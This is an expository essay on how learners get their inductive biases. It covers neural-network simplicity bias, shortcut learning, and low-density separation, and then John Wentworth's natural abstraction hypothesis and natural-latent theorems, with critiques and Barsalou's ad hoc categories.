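A neural network computes its answers using many adjustable parameters. Training usually starts with random parameter values and adjusts them by *gradient descent*, which changes them a little at a time to reduce errors on labelled examples. Modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples, so a network could fit every example and still answer new cases in almost any way. Yet networks often predict new cases well. The tennis example suggests that such a flexible learner would have no basis for these predictions without an inductive bias, so networks must have one, even if nobody designed it.

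### Simplicity from random parameters

Each setting of a neural network's parameters produces a function, which gives an output for every possible input. The *parameter-function map* takes each setting to the function it produces. Many settings can produce the same function, so if we choose parameters at random, some functions come up far more often than others. A function's prior probability is how often it comes up.

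Simple functions may come up more often because they leave more parameters free. Suppose a network has 100 parameters, each either 0 or 1. If a function requires particular values for 20 of them, 2⁸⁰ settings produce it, but if it requires particular values for 60, only 2⁴⁰ do. Each extra required value halves the function's probability, just as each extra bit does in the usual simplicity prior. In real networks, parameters don't divide so cleanly into fixed and free, so we have to measure the networks' priors.

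Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), measured how often a network with random parameters computes different functions of seven yes-or-no features. There are 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ possible functions (about 3 × 10³⁸). The researchers chose random parameters for a ten-layer network 100 million times, and each time wrote its 128 answers as a string of bits. They estimated each string's complexity with a compression method that gives short descriptions to strings with repeated parts. The most frequent functions were simple, and probability fell steeply as complexity rose.

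Earlier studies had found the same pattern, but they could hardly change the strength of the bias, so another property of networks might have explained why they succeed. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the initial parameters from a wider bell curve. In the type of network they used, this leads to a *chaotic regime*, in which small differences between inputs tend to grow from layer to layer.

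They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance. When the correct function was simple, networks with the ordinary prior made far fewer test errors than chaotic ones. When it was very complex, both did badly. Typically, the ordinary networks learned a function simpler than the correct one, and the chaotic networks learned a more complex one.

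The chaotic networks were still strongly biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. However, the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally probable, as was nearly the case with the ordinary prior. But if the probability is proportional to 2^(−0.8K), the functions of complexity 120 are together about a million times as probable as those of complexity 20. A simplicity prior that is only slightly too weak therefore produces mostly complex functions.

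Mingard and colleagues also used Bayes's rule to predict the results of training. If a function is wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs, its chance of fitting m random examples is about (1 − ε)ᵐ. With 20 examples, the chance is 85% for a function that is wrong on one of the 128 inputs, 7% for one that is wrong on 16, and about one in a million for one that is wrong on half of them. For each level of complexity, the researchers averaged this chance over the five most accurate functions they had found and multiplied the average by the prior for that level. They compared these predictions with 1,000 training runs.

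The predictions captured the main trends for three target functions and several training set sizes, in both ordinary and chaotic networks. This is good evidence that the prior matters, but the predictions cover only the complexity of the learned function, not which function the network will learn. The calculation also uses the correct function, which is unknown in real tasks. On handwritten digits and small photographs, a wider spread of initial parameters again made networks generalise worse, but those networks were too large for the full calculation.

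### What training adds

Mingard and colleagues treat gradient descent as roughly equivalent to drawing random parameter settings until one fits the examples. On this view, called the *volume hypothesis*, trained networks generalise because most settings that fit the examples also do well on new cases. The rival view is that gradient descent finds unusually good settings.

Earlier tests gave conflicting results. In 2024, Peleg and Hein drew random parameters until a network fitted a training set of up to 32 examples, and found that such networks generalised worse than trained ones. *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026) used more data and found that, in many cases, typical well-fitting networks generalised as well as or better than carefully trained ones.

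Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied training sets of intermediate size, using networks whose parameters could be only −1 or +1. Drawing random parameters until some fit 600 images would take far too long, so they used a random walk that changes a few parameters at a time and is steered away from levels of accuracy it has already visited often. How strongly it must be steered away from a level to even out the visits shows how common that level is. The table gives the accuracy of their smallest network on new images from ten categories, where chance is 10%.

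| Training images | Digits, typical fitting network | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, typical fitting network | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

With 30 images, a typical network that fit them was correct about three times as often as chance, so the network's design already provides a useful bias. Gradient descent nearly doubled that accuracy, but its advantage was much smaller with 300 images, which helps to reconcile the earlier results. Between 300 and 600 images, however, the advantage grew again in 4 of the 12 comparisons by Pakman and colleagues, so there may be no steady trend. It's also unclear how far the results apply to ordinary networks, whose parameters can take many values.

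Gradient descent may add a preference for simplicity through the order in which networks learn things. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with the Type V problem, in which a one-feature rule covers six of eight items and the other two are exceptions. They taught the problem to 207 people and trained a small network on each person's exact sequence of examples.

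When rule items and exceptions were mixed throughout, 30 of 63 people were using the rule alone by the third of five blocks, and 16 were using the rule with its exceptions. In the first block, people got only 44% of the exceptions right, which is worse than guessing and suggests that they were applying the rule to the exceptions. The networks also tended to learn the rule first. When exceptions were introduced gradually, the share that had learned both the rule and the exceptions by the end rose from 44% to 65% among people and from 41% to 51% among networks.

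Rubruck and colleagues explain that a network with small initial parameters first learns the features that account for most of the labels. It may then nearly stop responding to the other features, so later errors do little to restore its response. The networks resemble people partly because the researchers chose the learning rate and noise to match human accuracy.

### When a simple fit deserves trust

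Even if networks favour simple functions, we still need a reason to expect those functions to be right. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues gave training images random labels, and ordinary networks learned nearly all the labels. So we can't explain the networks' success on real labels by saying they can represent only a few functions.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that this leaves a gap in explanations such as Mingard and colleagues'. Classical learning theory guarantees that accuracy on the examples will carry over to new cases if the learner chooses from a limited class of functions. As with the 109 tennis concepts, the functions needn't be simple. The newer explanations instead concern the simplicity of the single function a network learns. That simplicity depends on the description language, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know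 of no comparable theorem linking it to success on new cases. Calling the preference "Occam's razor", after the old advice to favour simpler explanations, can hide the assumption that the correct functions are simple.

A formula that Mingard and colleagues cite shows where this assumption matters. If P(S) is the chance that random parameters fit all m training examples, the error on new cases should be at most about

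ln(1/P(S)) / m.

Suppose there are 200 examples with two possible labels. If P(S) is 2⁻²⁰, the limit on the error rate is about 7%. With random labels, P(S) averages 2⁻²⁰⁰, which gives a limit of 69%, higher than the 50% expected from guessing. The formula is useful only if the labels suit the network's prior, and no theorem about networks can guarantee that they will.

Mingard and colleagues accept that the data must have suitable structure, and suggest that we can learn something about the structure of nature from the success of networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that we can't infer that the world is simple from the success of networks and then use that simplicity to explain their success. They also consider whether some of the simplicity comes from how people collect and organise data. This seems especially likely for categories. The labels on a set of photographs name kinds that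 people already found worth naming, so people have done much of the category formation before a network learns "frog" or "truck".

### Textures and shortcuts

A simple function can fit the training data for the wrong reason. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that image networks trained on ImageNet relied more on texture than on shape, and that making them rely more on shape improved their accuracy and robustness. Researchers now treat this as a case of *shortcut learning*, in which a network uses an easy feature that happens to go with the label. For example, a network may learn to recognise water birds by the water behind them, and then fail to recognise one on land.

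In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue that the apparent preference for superficial features in these findings changes with the amount of data. They propose that a network behaves as if it were choosing the shortest two-part code for the labels. Suppose a rule based on colour takes 50 bits to state and then 0.7 bits per label, a rule based on shape takes 1,000 bits and then 0.3 per label, and a list of faint watermarks takes 5,000 bits and then 0.1 per label.

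| Training images | Colour | Shape | Watermarks | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 750 | 1,300 | 5,100 | colour |
| 10,000 | 7,050 | 4,000 | 6,000 | shape |
| 100,000 | 70,050 | 31,000 | 15,000 | watermarks |

If only shape, and not colour or the watermarks, still predicts the label outside the training data, the network is most reliable when trained on a moderate amount of data. With less data, its simplicity bias leads it to use colour, which is simple. The same bias delays it from memorising the watermarks, which it can do once it has more data.

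Marty and colleagues tested the account by training networks to sort handwritten digits into small and large numbers. Colour and watermarks also predicted the label in the training data. The researchers estimated each rule's length from how quickly a network learned it when the other features were uninformative. They then trained networks on all the features together and shuffled one feature at a time to see how much accuracy fell. The predicted and observed amounts of data at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976. Making the colours less reliable led networks to switch to shape earlier, and adding more watermark patterns delayed the switch to watermarks.

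The networks shifted gradually from one feature to another, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. The theory also measures simplicity by how fast the same kind of network learns, so it doesn't explain why colour is easier for a network to learn than shape. Still, it goes beyond the observation that networks take shortcuts by predicting how much data they need before they stop.

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, instead directly changed the strength of the bias in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They made the models simpler or more complex, for example by smoothing the function that each unit applies to its input. They counted a model as simpler if it responded more to gradual changes across an image than to fine detail.

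Smoothing one model raised its accuracy from 90.2% to 92.3% on one test set that differed somewhat from the training data, and from 86.0% to 87.2% on another. But it also lowered accuracy from 41% to 27% on images whose pixels an attacker had changed slightly to cause mistakes. Chang and colleagues connect this to an earlier argument that resisting such changes requires a more complex boundary. The best strength of smoothing also varied between tasks and models. On photographs from wildlife cameras, two of the models did best with some smoothing, while the third did best when it was made slightly more complex.

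### Boundaries in sparse regions

Ordinary training penalises a network for wrong or unsure answers only on labelled examples. The density of unlabelled examples therefore has no effect on training, and nothing requires the network to put its boundaries in the gaps between clusters.

Some semi-supervised methods add the assumption that boundaries between categories run through sparse regions (*low-density separation*). One way to apply it is to penalise a network for uncertain predictions on unlabelled examples. Predictions are least certain near a boundary, so training can reduce the penalty by moving the boundary to where there are few unlabelled examples.

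We can see this in the earlier example, where the labelled shapes are at 3 and 7 and most unlabelled shapes are near 2 or 6. Suppose the network gives B a probability of 12% one unit below its boundary and 88% one unit above. If the penalty is the entropy of the answer, it averages 0.28 bits for unlabelled shapes at 2 and 6 when the boundary is at 5, and 0.13 bits when the boundary is at 4.

However, the network could also leave the boundary at 5 and switch from A to B more abruptly. It would then be sure about nearly every shape, and the penalty would almost disappear even if the boundary did not lie in a gap. The method therefore needs a limit on how sharply answers can change, which is a kind of simplicity. It also needs suitable features, because the layers of a network stretch and fold the space of inputs. A gap between clusters of pixel values may disappear in a later layer, and a new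 gap may open elsewhere.

### Children and networks with few labels

The features a learner notices can matter more than the number of labels it gets. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) compared 24 children aged five to seven with image networks. In each task, the children saw six pairs of unfamiliar objects and heard labels for one, three or all six pairs. Size, shape or surface pattern defined the category. In "aligned" tasks, an object in the category differed from one outside it only in the defining feature, while in the other tasks they also differed in other ways. The table gives the scores with one labelled pair.

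| Defining feature | Children, aligned | Networks, aligned | Children, not aligned | Networks, not aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Shape | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Pattern | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Children did best on shape and worst on size, while the networks did the reverse. More labels made no reliable difference to the children's performance overall. More labels helped the networks with shape, but only when the pairs were aligned. In that case, the score rose from 0.53 to 0.80 with all six labels. Qiu and Leong relate the networks' weakness with shape to earlier findings of texture bias. The networks' success with size fits a preference for easily measured features, since a larger object covers more pixels.

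The networks and children saw the same pictures, but they differed in training, scoring and prior experience. During training, the networks received a signal showing whether the two items in each unlabelled pair belonged to the same category, while the children heard only "Look at these!" The experiment therefore can't show how well either group finds clusters on its own. The children's score counted only how many of the six category members they picked out, so a child who chose everything would have scored perfectly, whereas the networks' score included mistakes on non-members. The children also had years of experience with objects and their names. The results are better evidence that the children and networks noticed different features than that one group learned better from few labels.

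### Words that fit an encoder's clusters

In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) tested what happens when a learner can't change its features. An *encoder* is a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, which is a point in a feature space. Vera took an encoder already trained on a large image collection, kept its parameters fixed, and taught simple learners nonsense words for regions of its feature space.

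Some words named a single kind of object, such as frogs. Others covered two kinds that were close together, moderately far or very far apart in the encoder's space. Each learner saw five examples of each of three words and then named new images, so chance accuracy was 0.333.

| What each word covered | Nearest average | Nearest examples | Straight boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind | 0.943 | 0.932 | 0.949 |
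| Two kinds, close | 0.847 | 0.833 | 0.843 |
| Two kinds, moderately far apart | 0.654 | 0.650 | 0.641 |
| Two kinds, very far apart | 0.530 | 0.529 | 0.535 |

The score of 0.53 in the last row is well above chance (0.333), although Vera describes it as approaching chance, so the learners found these categories hard but not impossible to learn. The decline was nearly the same for all three methods, even though a learner that remembers individual examples doesn't need a category to form one region. Five examples of a two-part category may be too few for that learner to benefit from remembering them.

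Some of the errors behind the decline may also come from confusing similar kinds that have different names. Mistaking a cat for a dog still gives the right word if one word covers both, but it gives the wrong word if cats share a word with ships and dogs share another with trucks. Words that group distant kinds are likely to split up similar kinds in this way.

Vera's follow-up experiment largely avoids this problem by comparing each two-kind word with two words for single, unrelated kinds. It measured the distance between the kinds in 100 pairs, both in the encoder's space and in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Accuracy was about 0.88 for pairs that were close in the encoder's space and 0.82 for pairs that were far apart, whether or not their meanings were related. The difference is much smaller than in the table, partly because few of these pairs were extremely far apart.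 Distance in the encoder's space explained about a quarter of the variation in accuracy that distance in meaning left unexplained. Distance in meaning added almost nothing to what distance in the encoder's space explained.

Density and simplicity make the same prediction here, because two distant kinds form separate clusters and a boundary around both takes longer to describe than a boundary around one. The experiment does show that the encoder's space, more than the meanings of the words, determined which new words were easy to learn. When Vera replaced the encoder's output with random numbers, accuracy fell to 0.30. A network that can still adjust its encoder could bring distant kinds closer together, so a category that is hard to learn from five examples in a fixed space may become easy after more training.

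## Shared information as a test of natural categories

Vera's learners found a new word easy to learn when it fitted the clusters in one encoder's feature space, but another encoder might have different clusters. John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), has proposed a test that doesn't depend on distances in any one feature space. Under his test, a category is natural if it carries information that many parts of the world share. A robin's song, feathers and DNA each show that it is a robin, so that fact is shared information. The exact angle of one feather isn't shared, because nothing else about the bird reveals it.

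### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An *abstraction* is a summary that keeps some information about a thing and discards the rest. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* makes three claims:

- The world can be summarised: a short summary of a thing contains nearly everything about it that helps to predict things far away.
- People use these summaries, which are mostly the ones behind everyday concepts.
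- Other learners converge on them, including animals and AI systems with very different designs.

In *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Wentworth illustrates the first claim with a water bottle. The bottle has an enormous number of particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid.

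Wentworth's explanation is that things directly affect only their neighbours, so an influence has to travel in many small steps and picks up noise at each one. Suppose a yes-or-no message passes along a chain in which each link flips it 1% of the time. After 10 links the message is right 91% of the time, and after 100 links only 57%. According to a result Wentworth calls the telephone theorem, the only information that still matters over a long enough distance is information that is passed on almost perfectly at every step.

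The theorem says nothing about minds, so it can't establish the other two claims. (A later section covers the evidence that different learners converge.)

### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give an exact definition of a summary of shared information. A *latent variable*, or latent, is an unobserved quantity that a learner uses to explain or summarise observed ones. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, such as two groups of a fruit's features, and let Λ be a latent. The definition has two conditions:

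- *Mediation*: once we know Λ, the parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂|Λ) = P(X₁|Λ) × P(X₂|Λ).
- *Redundancy*: each part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The bias of a die is a mediator between its rolls. Early rolls help us predict later ones only because they are evidence of the bias, so they don't help someone who already knows the bias. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of its photograph, since any patch shows it.

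Either condition is easy to meet on its own. A complete description of X₁ is a mediator, because once we know everything about X₁, we can learn nothing more about it from X₂. A constant is redundant, because we can recover it from anything. A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can determine the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn nothing about the molecules in one chunk from those in a distant one.

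### What one learner can guarantee about another

Two learners can make all the same predictions and still explain the world differently. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob models them with a large neural network. The question is whether Bob's model must contain Alice's concept of the bias.

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem assumes that Alice and Bob both reason by Bayes's rule, agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about these parts. It also assumes that each learner's latent is a mediator. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

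To prove the "if" half, we fix the value of Bob's latent, which makes X₁ and X₂ independent. We can calculate Alice's latent from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and the two calculations always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. So fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's.

The "only if" half relies on Bob being free to choose any mediator as his latent. He could choose X₁ itself, which is always a mediator, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. He could also choose X₂, so her latent must be a function of each variable alone, which is the redundancy condition.

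The first half of the proof shows that any mediator determines any redundant variable. A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so every other mediator determines it, and it determines every other redundant variable. This makes it the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other and can differ only in how they label the same information.

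The theorem also has an approximate version. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ still share ε_m bits once we know Bob's latent, and that each part leaves at most ε_r bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Bob's latent then leaves at most

ε_m + 2ε_r

bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell work through the case of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_m is zero, and the bias must determine the winner to within about 0.12 bits.

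The guarantee means only that someone could in principle calculate Alice's concept from Bob's latent. Bob may have no word for the concept and never use it, and the calculation may be very hard.

### Ten features and one label

Suppose the group from the discussion of circularity and everything outside it are two equally common kinds. Each of the ten yes-or-no features still agrees with the kind 90% of the time, with independent errors, so the kind is exactly a mediator.

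To check redundancy, we can again take a majority vote in each group of five features. A vote is wrong only if at least three of the five features don't match the kind, which happens 0.86% of the time. This error rate leaves at most about 0.07 bits of uncertainty about the kind, compared with 1 bit before we saw any features. The average uncertainty is 0.043 bits, below this bound because a unanimous vote is much more reliable than a vote of three to two. The kind is therefore very nearly a natural latent.

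| Features in each part | Majority vote wrong | Uncertainty about the kind, given one part | Most that any other mediator can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.14 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 5 | 0.86% | 0.043 bits | 0.086 bits |

If each part has five features, any learner that fully explains why the two parts are related must have a latent that nearly determines the kind. This guarantee is of little use when each part has only one feature.

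There are 126 ways to split ten features into two groups of five, and all give the same figures. This formalises the reply that dogs form much the same group whether we classify them by DNA, face or bark. The test also rejects Yudkowsky's "wiggins". If eye colour and hair colour are independent, they share no information, and the only natural latent over them is a constant.

The test tends to pick fine distinctions over coarse ones. Suppose a group of animals is half cats, a quarter terriers and a quarter hounds, and either half of an animal's features is enough to tell which of the three it is. The label "dog or cat" is redundant, but it isn't a mediator, because among the dogs the two halves of the features still share one bit about the breed. The natural latent is the three-way label "cat, terrier or hound". One suggestion for recovering "dog" is to apply the test again with breeds as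 the parts, so that "dog" summarises what the breeds have in common.

Wentworth also applies the test to the members of a category. A single dog may have three legs, but any thousand dogs will show that dogs usually have four. If the two parts are separate groups of a thousand dogs, the general properties of dogs are approximately a natural latent between them. A category then has two natural latents, one for whether a given thing belongs to it and one for what its members are generally like.

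### Where density and simplicity went

This test still uses density, in the sense of Yudkowsky's first statement. In the ten-feature example, a thing has all ten features with probability 0.17. That is about 180 times the probability if the features were independent, which would be 1/1,024. Once we know the kind, the excess disappears, because the probability of any combination is then the product of the features' separate probabilities within that kind. A mediator, such as the kind in this example, is a variable that accounts for all the unusually high density linking the parts.

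Stretching the scales unevenly doesn't change the result of this test, as with Yudkowsky's comparison. But the test can't find a cluster in a single feature, because there is no second part to share information with.

Natural latents are simple only in part. A natural latent is the mediator that carries the least information, but the rule for finding it need not be short. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two patches of ten black or white pixels, random except that the number of black pixels is odd in both patches or even in both. Whether the number is odd is an exact natural latent, but anyone who looks at only nine pixels of a patch learns nothing about it. A rule of this kind made Type VI the hardest problem for people in Shepard's experiment.

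The test excludes gerrymandered categories, but for a different reason than description length does. If we sort fruit by whether it exactly matches one of the sixteen measured lemons, nearly every new lemon is grouped with the oranges. The features in that mixed group still predict one another, so the label isn't a mediator. A learner with limited time still needs to prefer labels that are easy to compute.

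### How toddlers learn "apple"

Wentworth's main informal argument for the hypothesis is about language. A toddler needs about one to three examples to learn what "apple" means. A one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so there are 2^(8,000,000) possible images and 2^(2^(8,000,000)) ways to divide them into those that show an apple and those that don't. As in the tennis example, a learner with no inductive bias would have to see every image.

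Wentworth concludes that the toddler must have a limited stock of candidate categories before hearing the word, though that stock can be large. If each candidate appears in one scene in a thousand, independently of the others, a single scene labelled "apple" eliminates 999 of every 1,000 wrong candidates, and three scenes leave about one wrong candidate in a billion.

The toddler's candidates must also be much the same as those of the adults, who have seen different apples. Two people who have seen different samples can both learn only redundant information, meaning information that each sample reveals on its own, so a shared language has to rely on it.

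The counting part of the argument shows that toddlers have a strong inductive bias, but not that the bias comes from the structure of the world. Toddlers and adults have similar brains, which could supply similar candidate concepts even if the world favoured none of them. Apples also interest people because people eat them. The argument is therefore good evidence that people share a stock of concepts, but much weaker evidence that a very different learner would share it.

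### Who chooses the parts

The theorem assumes that both learners already agree on two parts, and the table shows how much depends on the choice of parts. The choice can even create shared information, since the sum and difference of two independent features can be correlated. Choosing parts therefore raises the same problem as choosing features.

Wentworth replies that the choice of parts follows from physics. Things interact directly only with what is near them, so the sensible parts are separate regions of space and time, and a variable that mixes distant regions isn't a sensible one. How a learner describes the inside of each region makes no difference. Critics have answered that useful descriptions can combine regions. Physicists, for example, often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's position relative to it. Dividing space into regions also does little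 to separate a fruit's colour from its shape, since both are in the same place.

The parts must also be the right size. No single atom in a dog shows that it belongs to a dog, so "dog" isn't redundant over individual atoms, as Wentworth accepts. A weaker condition would require only that we can still recognise the dog after removing any one atom, but that is too easy to meet. An intermediate condition might require that most random samples of 2% of the atoms be enough to identify the dog. However, the obvious way to write this down allows artificial counterexamples, and Wentworth has described the problem as unsolved.

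### Exact latents are rare

An exact natural latent requires f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) to always agree. In the ten-feature example, any combination of the first five features can occur with any combination of the other five, however rarely, so the functions can always agree only if both equal the same constant. A constant doesn't explain why the features go together, so even this tidy example has no exact natural latent.

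Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting cases are usually approximate, which is why the error bounds matter. The bounds are useful only when the features are reliable. If each of the ten features agreed with the kind 70% of the time instead of 90%, five of them would leave about 0.55 bits of uncertainty about the kind. The limit for another learner's mediator would then be 1.1 bits, which is uninformative because the label carries only 1 bit. Many categories based on loose family resemblance may have this problem unless they have a great many features.

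Grouping observations into larger parts can improve the proven bound, which grows with the number of parts. Treating 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 parts gives a poor bound, and grouping them into two batches of 500 gives a much better one.

Wentworth and Lorell's post introducing their paper, also called *Natural Latents*, describes another improvement. An earlier version of the theory used latents with some randomness in them, which gave less satisfying guarantees. Wentworth and Lorell have since proved that wherever such a natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too. These results don't give the size of the errors for dogs or chairs, which someone would have to measure.

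### Memory limits and goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when learners share concepts, it is almost entirely because the learners are similar to each other. Its main example is a game on a grid of 36 pixels, each black or white. The player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. The score is the number of black pixels in the top half plus the number of white pixels in the bottom half.

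A program with plenty of memory can play perfectly using a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels, but one that has to be short will use the categories "top half" and "bottom half". The world is the same for both programs, so the categories seem to come from the memory limit. If we instead reward white pixels around the rim and black ones in the central four-by-four square, a short program will use "rim" and "centre". The learner's senses also matter, since a learner with a black-and-white camera has no use for "blue".

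In a reply published with the essay, Wentworth concedes that learners need to live in much the same environment. But if capable learners with different goals or different limits failed to converge, Wentworth would count that as some of the clearest evidence against the hypothesis. Wentworth argues that different senses only delay convergence. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet they developed concepts of both once their science was good enough.

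The reply applies only to learners that can do many different things and have reason to, which excludes a program that plays one game. A learner with enormous computing power could do without abstractions by simulating every particle, and a careless one could use bad abstractions and make bad predictions. Wentworth claims that correct reasoning that takes little computation uses natural abstractions.

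The game supports a modest version of this. At the start, the pixels are random and independent, so "top half" summarises nothing about them. Suppose an observer then sees a finished board without knowing which of the two scoring rules the player was following. The two rules require opposite colours for 18 of the 36 pixels, so any one of those 18 reveals the rule. The rule is then an exact natural latent over those pixels, whatever the observer's goals are. A category that was at first convenient for one player can now help others predict the board.

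A learner can behave capably without using natural abstractions internally. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth points out that a system would perform just as well if it encrypted everything it perceived, worked on what looks like noise, and decrypted the result before acting. Wentworth expects training and evolution to avoid such designs because they favour strategies that still work after small changes. This expectation is a conjecture about learning that the theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't cover.

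### Whether natural abstractions are discrete

The hypothesis would be impossible to test if every failure to converge could be explained by a learner's narrow abilities. Wentworth therefore adds that natural abstractions are roughly *discrete*, meaning that one learner may have the concept of a tree and another may lack it, but no learner should have a concept that is only slightly different from "tree". Goals and senses affect which of the available concepts a learner acquires, but not which concepts are available.

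Clustering provides an analogy. If points form six clumps in two rows of three, one method may find the six clumps, another the two rows, and another the three columns. The methods' boundaries will differ a little, but we wouldn't expect a smooth range of groupings between two clusters and six.

The theorem supports discreteness only for a whole natural latent. Any part of a spinning gear can be used to find the gear's speed of rotation, and its temperature too if the gear is evenly warm. The pair is shared information, but so are the speed multiplied by the temperature, the speed multiplied by the square of the temperature, and countless other combinations. Two learners could therefore have the same information and divide it into different concepts, much as turning the axes mixed size and brightness in the pictures of a ball. Nearly everyone would prefer speed and temperature as separate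 concepts, and that preference needs a further explanation. One explanation is that the two vary separately elsewhere, since a lump of metal that isn't spinning still has a temperature.

### Soares's doubts

Nate Soares, another AI alignment researcher, examined Wentworth's earlier work closely and sympathized with its aim but was unimpressed by its mathematics. He illustrates the aim with a box of gas. Anyone who knew the molecules' starting positions well enough, and had enough computing power, could predict the speed of one molecule a long time later. Without both, the best possible prediction uses only the average energy, and being somewhat more intelligent doesn't improve it. The hope is that "tree" and "window" are a little like "energy", so that even a mind far more capable than ours would find them useful.

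Soares had two main technical objections. One of the earlier theorems applied only to an infinite collection of variables and gave no usable result for a finite one, but the world has only finitely many windows. Another theorem assumed that a short summary of the observations exists, which was most of what Soares wanted explained. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap.

The 2025 theorem answers the first objection, since it needs only two parts and gives its errors in bits. It doesn't answer the second, because it shows what follows if a natural latent exists, and under what conditions an exact one exists, but not why ordinary objects should have approximate ones. Few people work on these questions. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the whole field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

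Soares also expects that any definition loose enough to include windows will include a great many other things, and that a mind's design, training and goals will determine which of them it notices. If so, the list could still be discrete, but the third claim would be considerably weaker. If the list had a million entries and two learners each picked 10,000 at random, they would have about 100 in common. Learners in the same environment don't pick at random, so the overlap should be larger, but how much larger depends on how similar their needs are.

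## Categories that depend on purposes and explanations

Some useful categories seem to be neither dense regions nor natural latents. People in a burning house need the category "things to take with us", which may include a child, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. These have little in common apart from being worth saving, and the dog is much more like other mammals than like the stereo.

### A word for one collector's rocks

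Readers raised a similar problem in the comments on *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*. Yudkowsky compares someone who coins "wiggin" for no reason to a detective who has no evidence against anyone but suggests investigating a particular stranger. There are so many possible concepts that merely singling one out requires a reason.

One reader replied with the example of a vanadium collector who can carry only small rocks. Size and vanadium content are unrelated, but the collector calls small rocks that contain vanadium "spargs", because "I found 5 spargs today" is quicker to say than the full description.

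Suppose a plain has 10,000 rocks, of which a tenth are small and a tenth contain vanadium. About 100 are both, as we would expect by chance, so calling these rocks "spargs" looks as arbitrary as the word "wiggin". Yudkowsky answered that a regularity need not come from an object's physical properties. Someone who watches the collector come home will see spargs far more often than on the plain. If the collector keeps all 100 in a yard, being in the yard is a third property. If the three properties were independent, we would expect one rock in 10,000 to have them all, but one in 100 does. Spargs therefore occupy a region of unusually high density in a feature space that includes location.

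Another reader imagined a film-maker looking for a black-haired, green-eyed actor, and argued that "wiggin" would still not name a natural group. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the word would name a natural group, but only around the film studio, where such people would be unusually common.

The reply has a limit, because the collector needs the word before carrying home the first rock, when there is no correlation to observe. The purpose precedes the cluster, as with the finished boards in the pixel game. Simplicity still matters, because if the collector chose 100 rocks by lottery, they would be just as concentrated in the yard, but nobody could look at a rock on the plain and tell whether it belonged.

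### Categories made for a goal

Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, studied categories that people form to achieve a goal, such as things to take from a burning house. By definition, these categories cut across the properties that usually go together in the world, and most people rarely think of them.

People still agree about which members of ad hoc categories are typical. Twelve students rated examples from nine ad hoc categories, such as "plunder taken by conquerors", and nine common ones, such as "fruit". The average correlation between two students' ratings was 0.56 for the ad hoc categories and 0.50 for the common ones, but the difference was not reliable.

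The two kinds of category differ more in how easily they come to mind. In another experiment, 24 students saw sets of four items and tried to name a category that included them all. One set was "move to the remote reaches of Wyoming", "sail around the world", "go to Mexico" and "become a drunk in Detroit". Half the students first read a short story for each set. The story for this set was about a man who had double-crossed the Mafia. The table shows how easy the students found the task on a scale from 1 to 7.

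| Items | With a story | Without a story |
|---|---|---|
| From a common category | 6.83 | 6.94 |
| From an ad hoc category | 6.33 | 4.29 |
| Unrelated | 1.31 | 1.97 |

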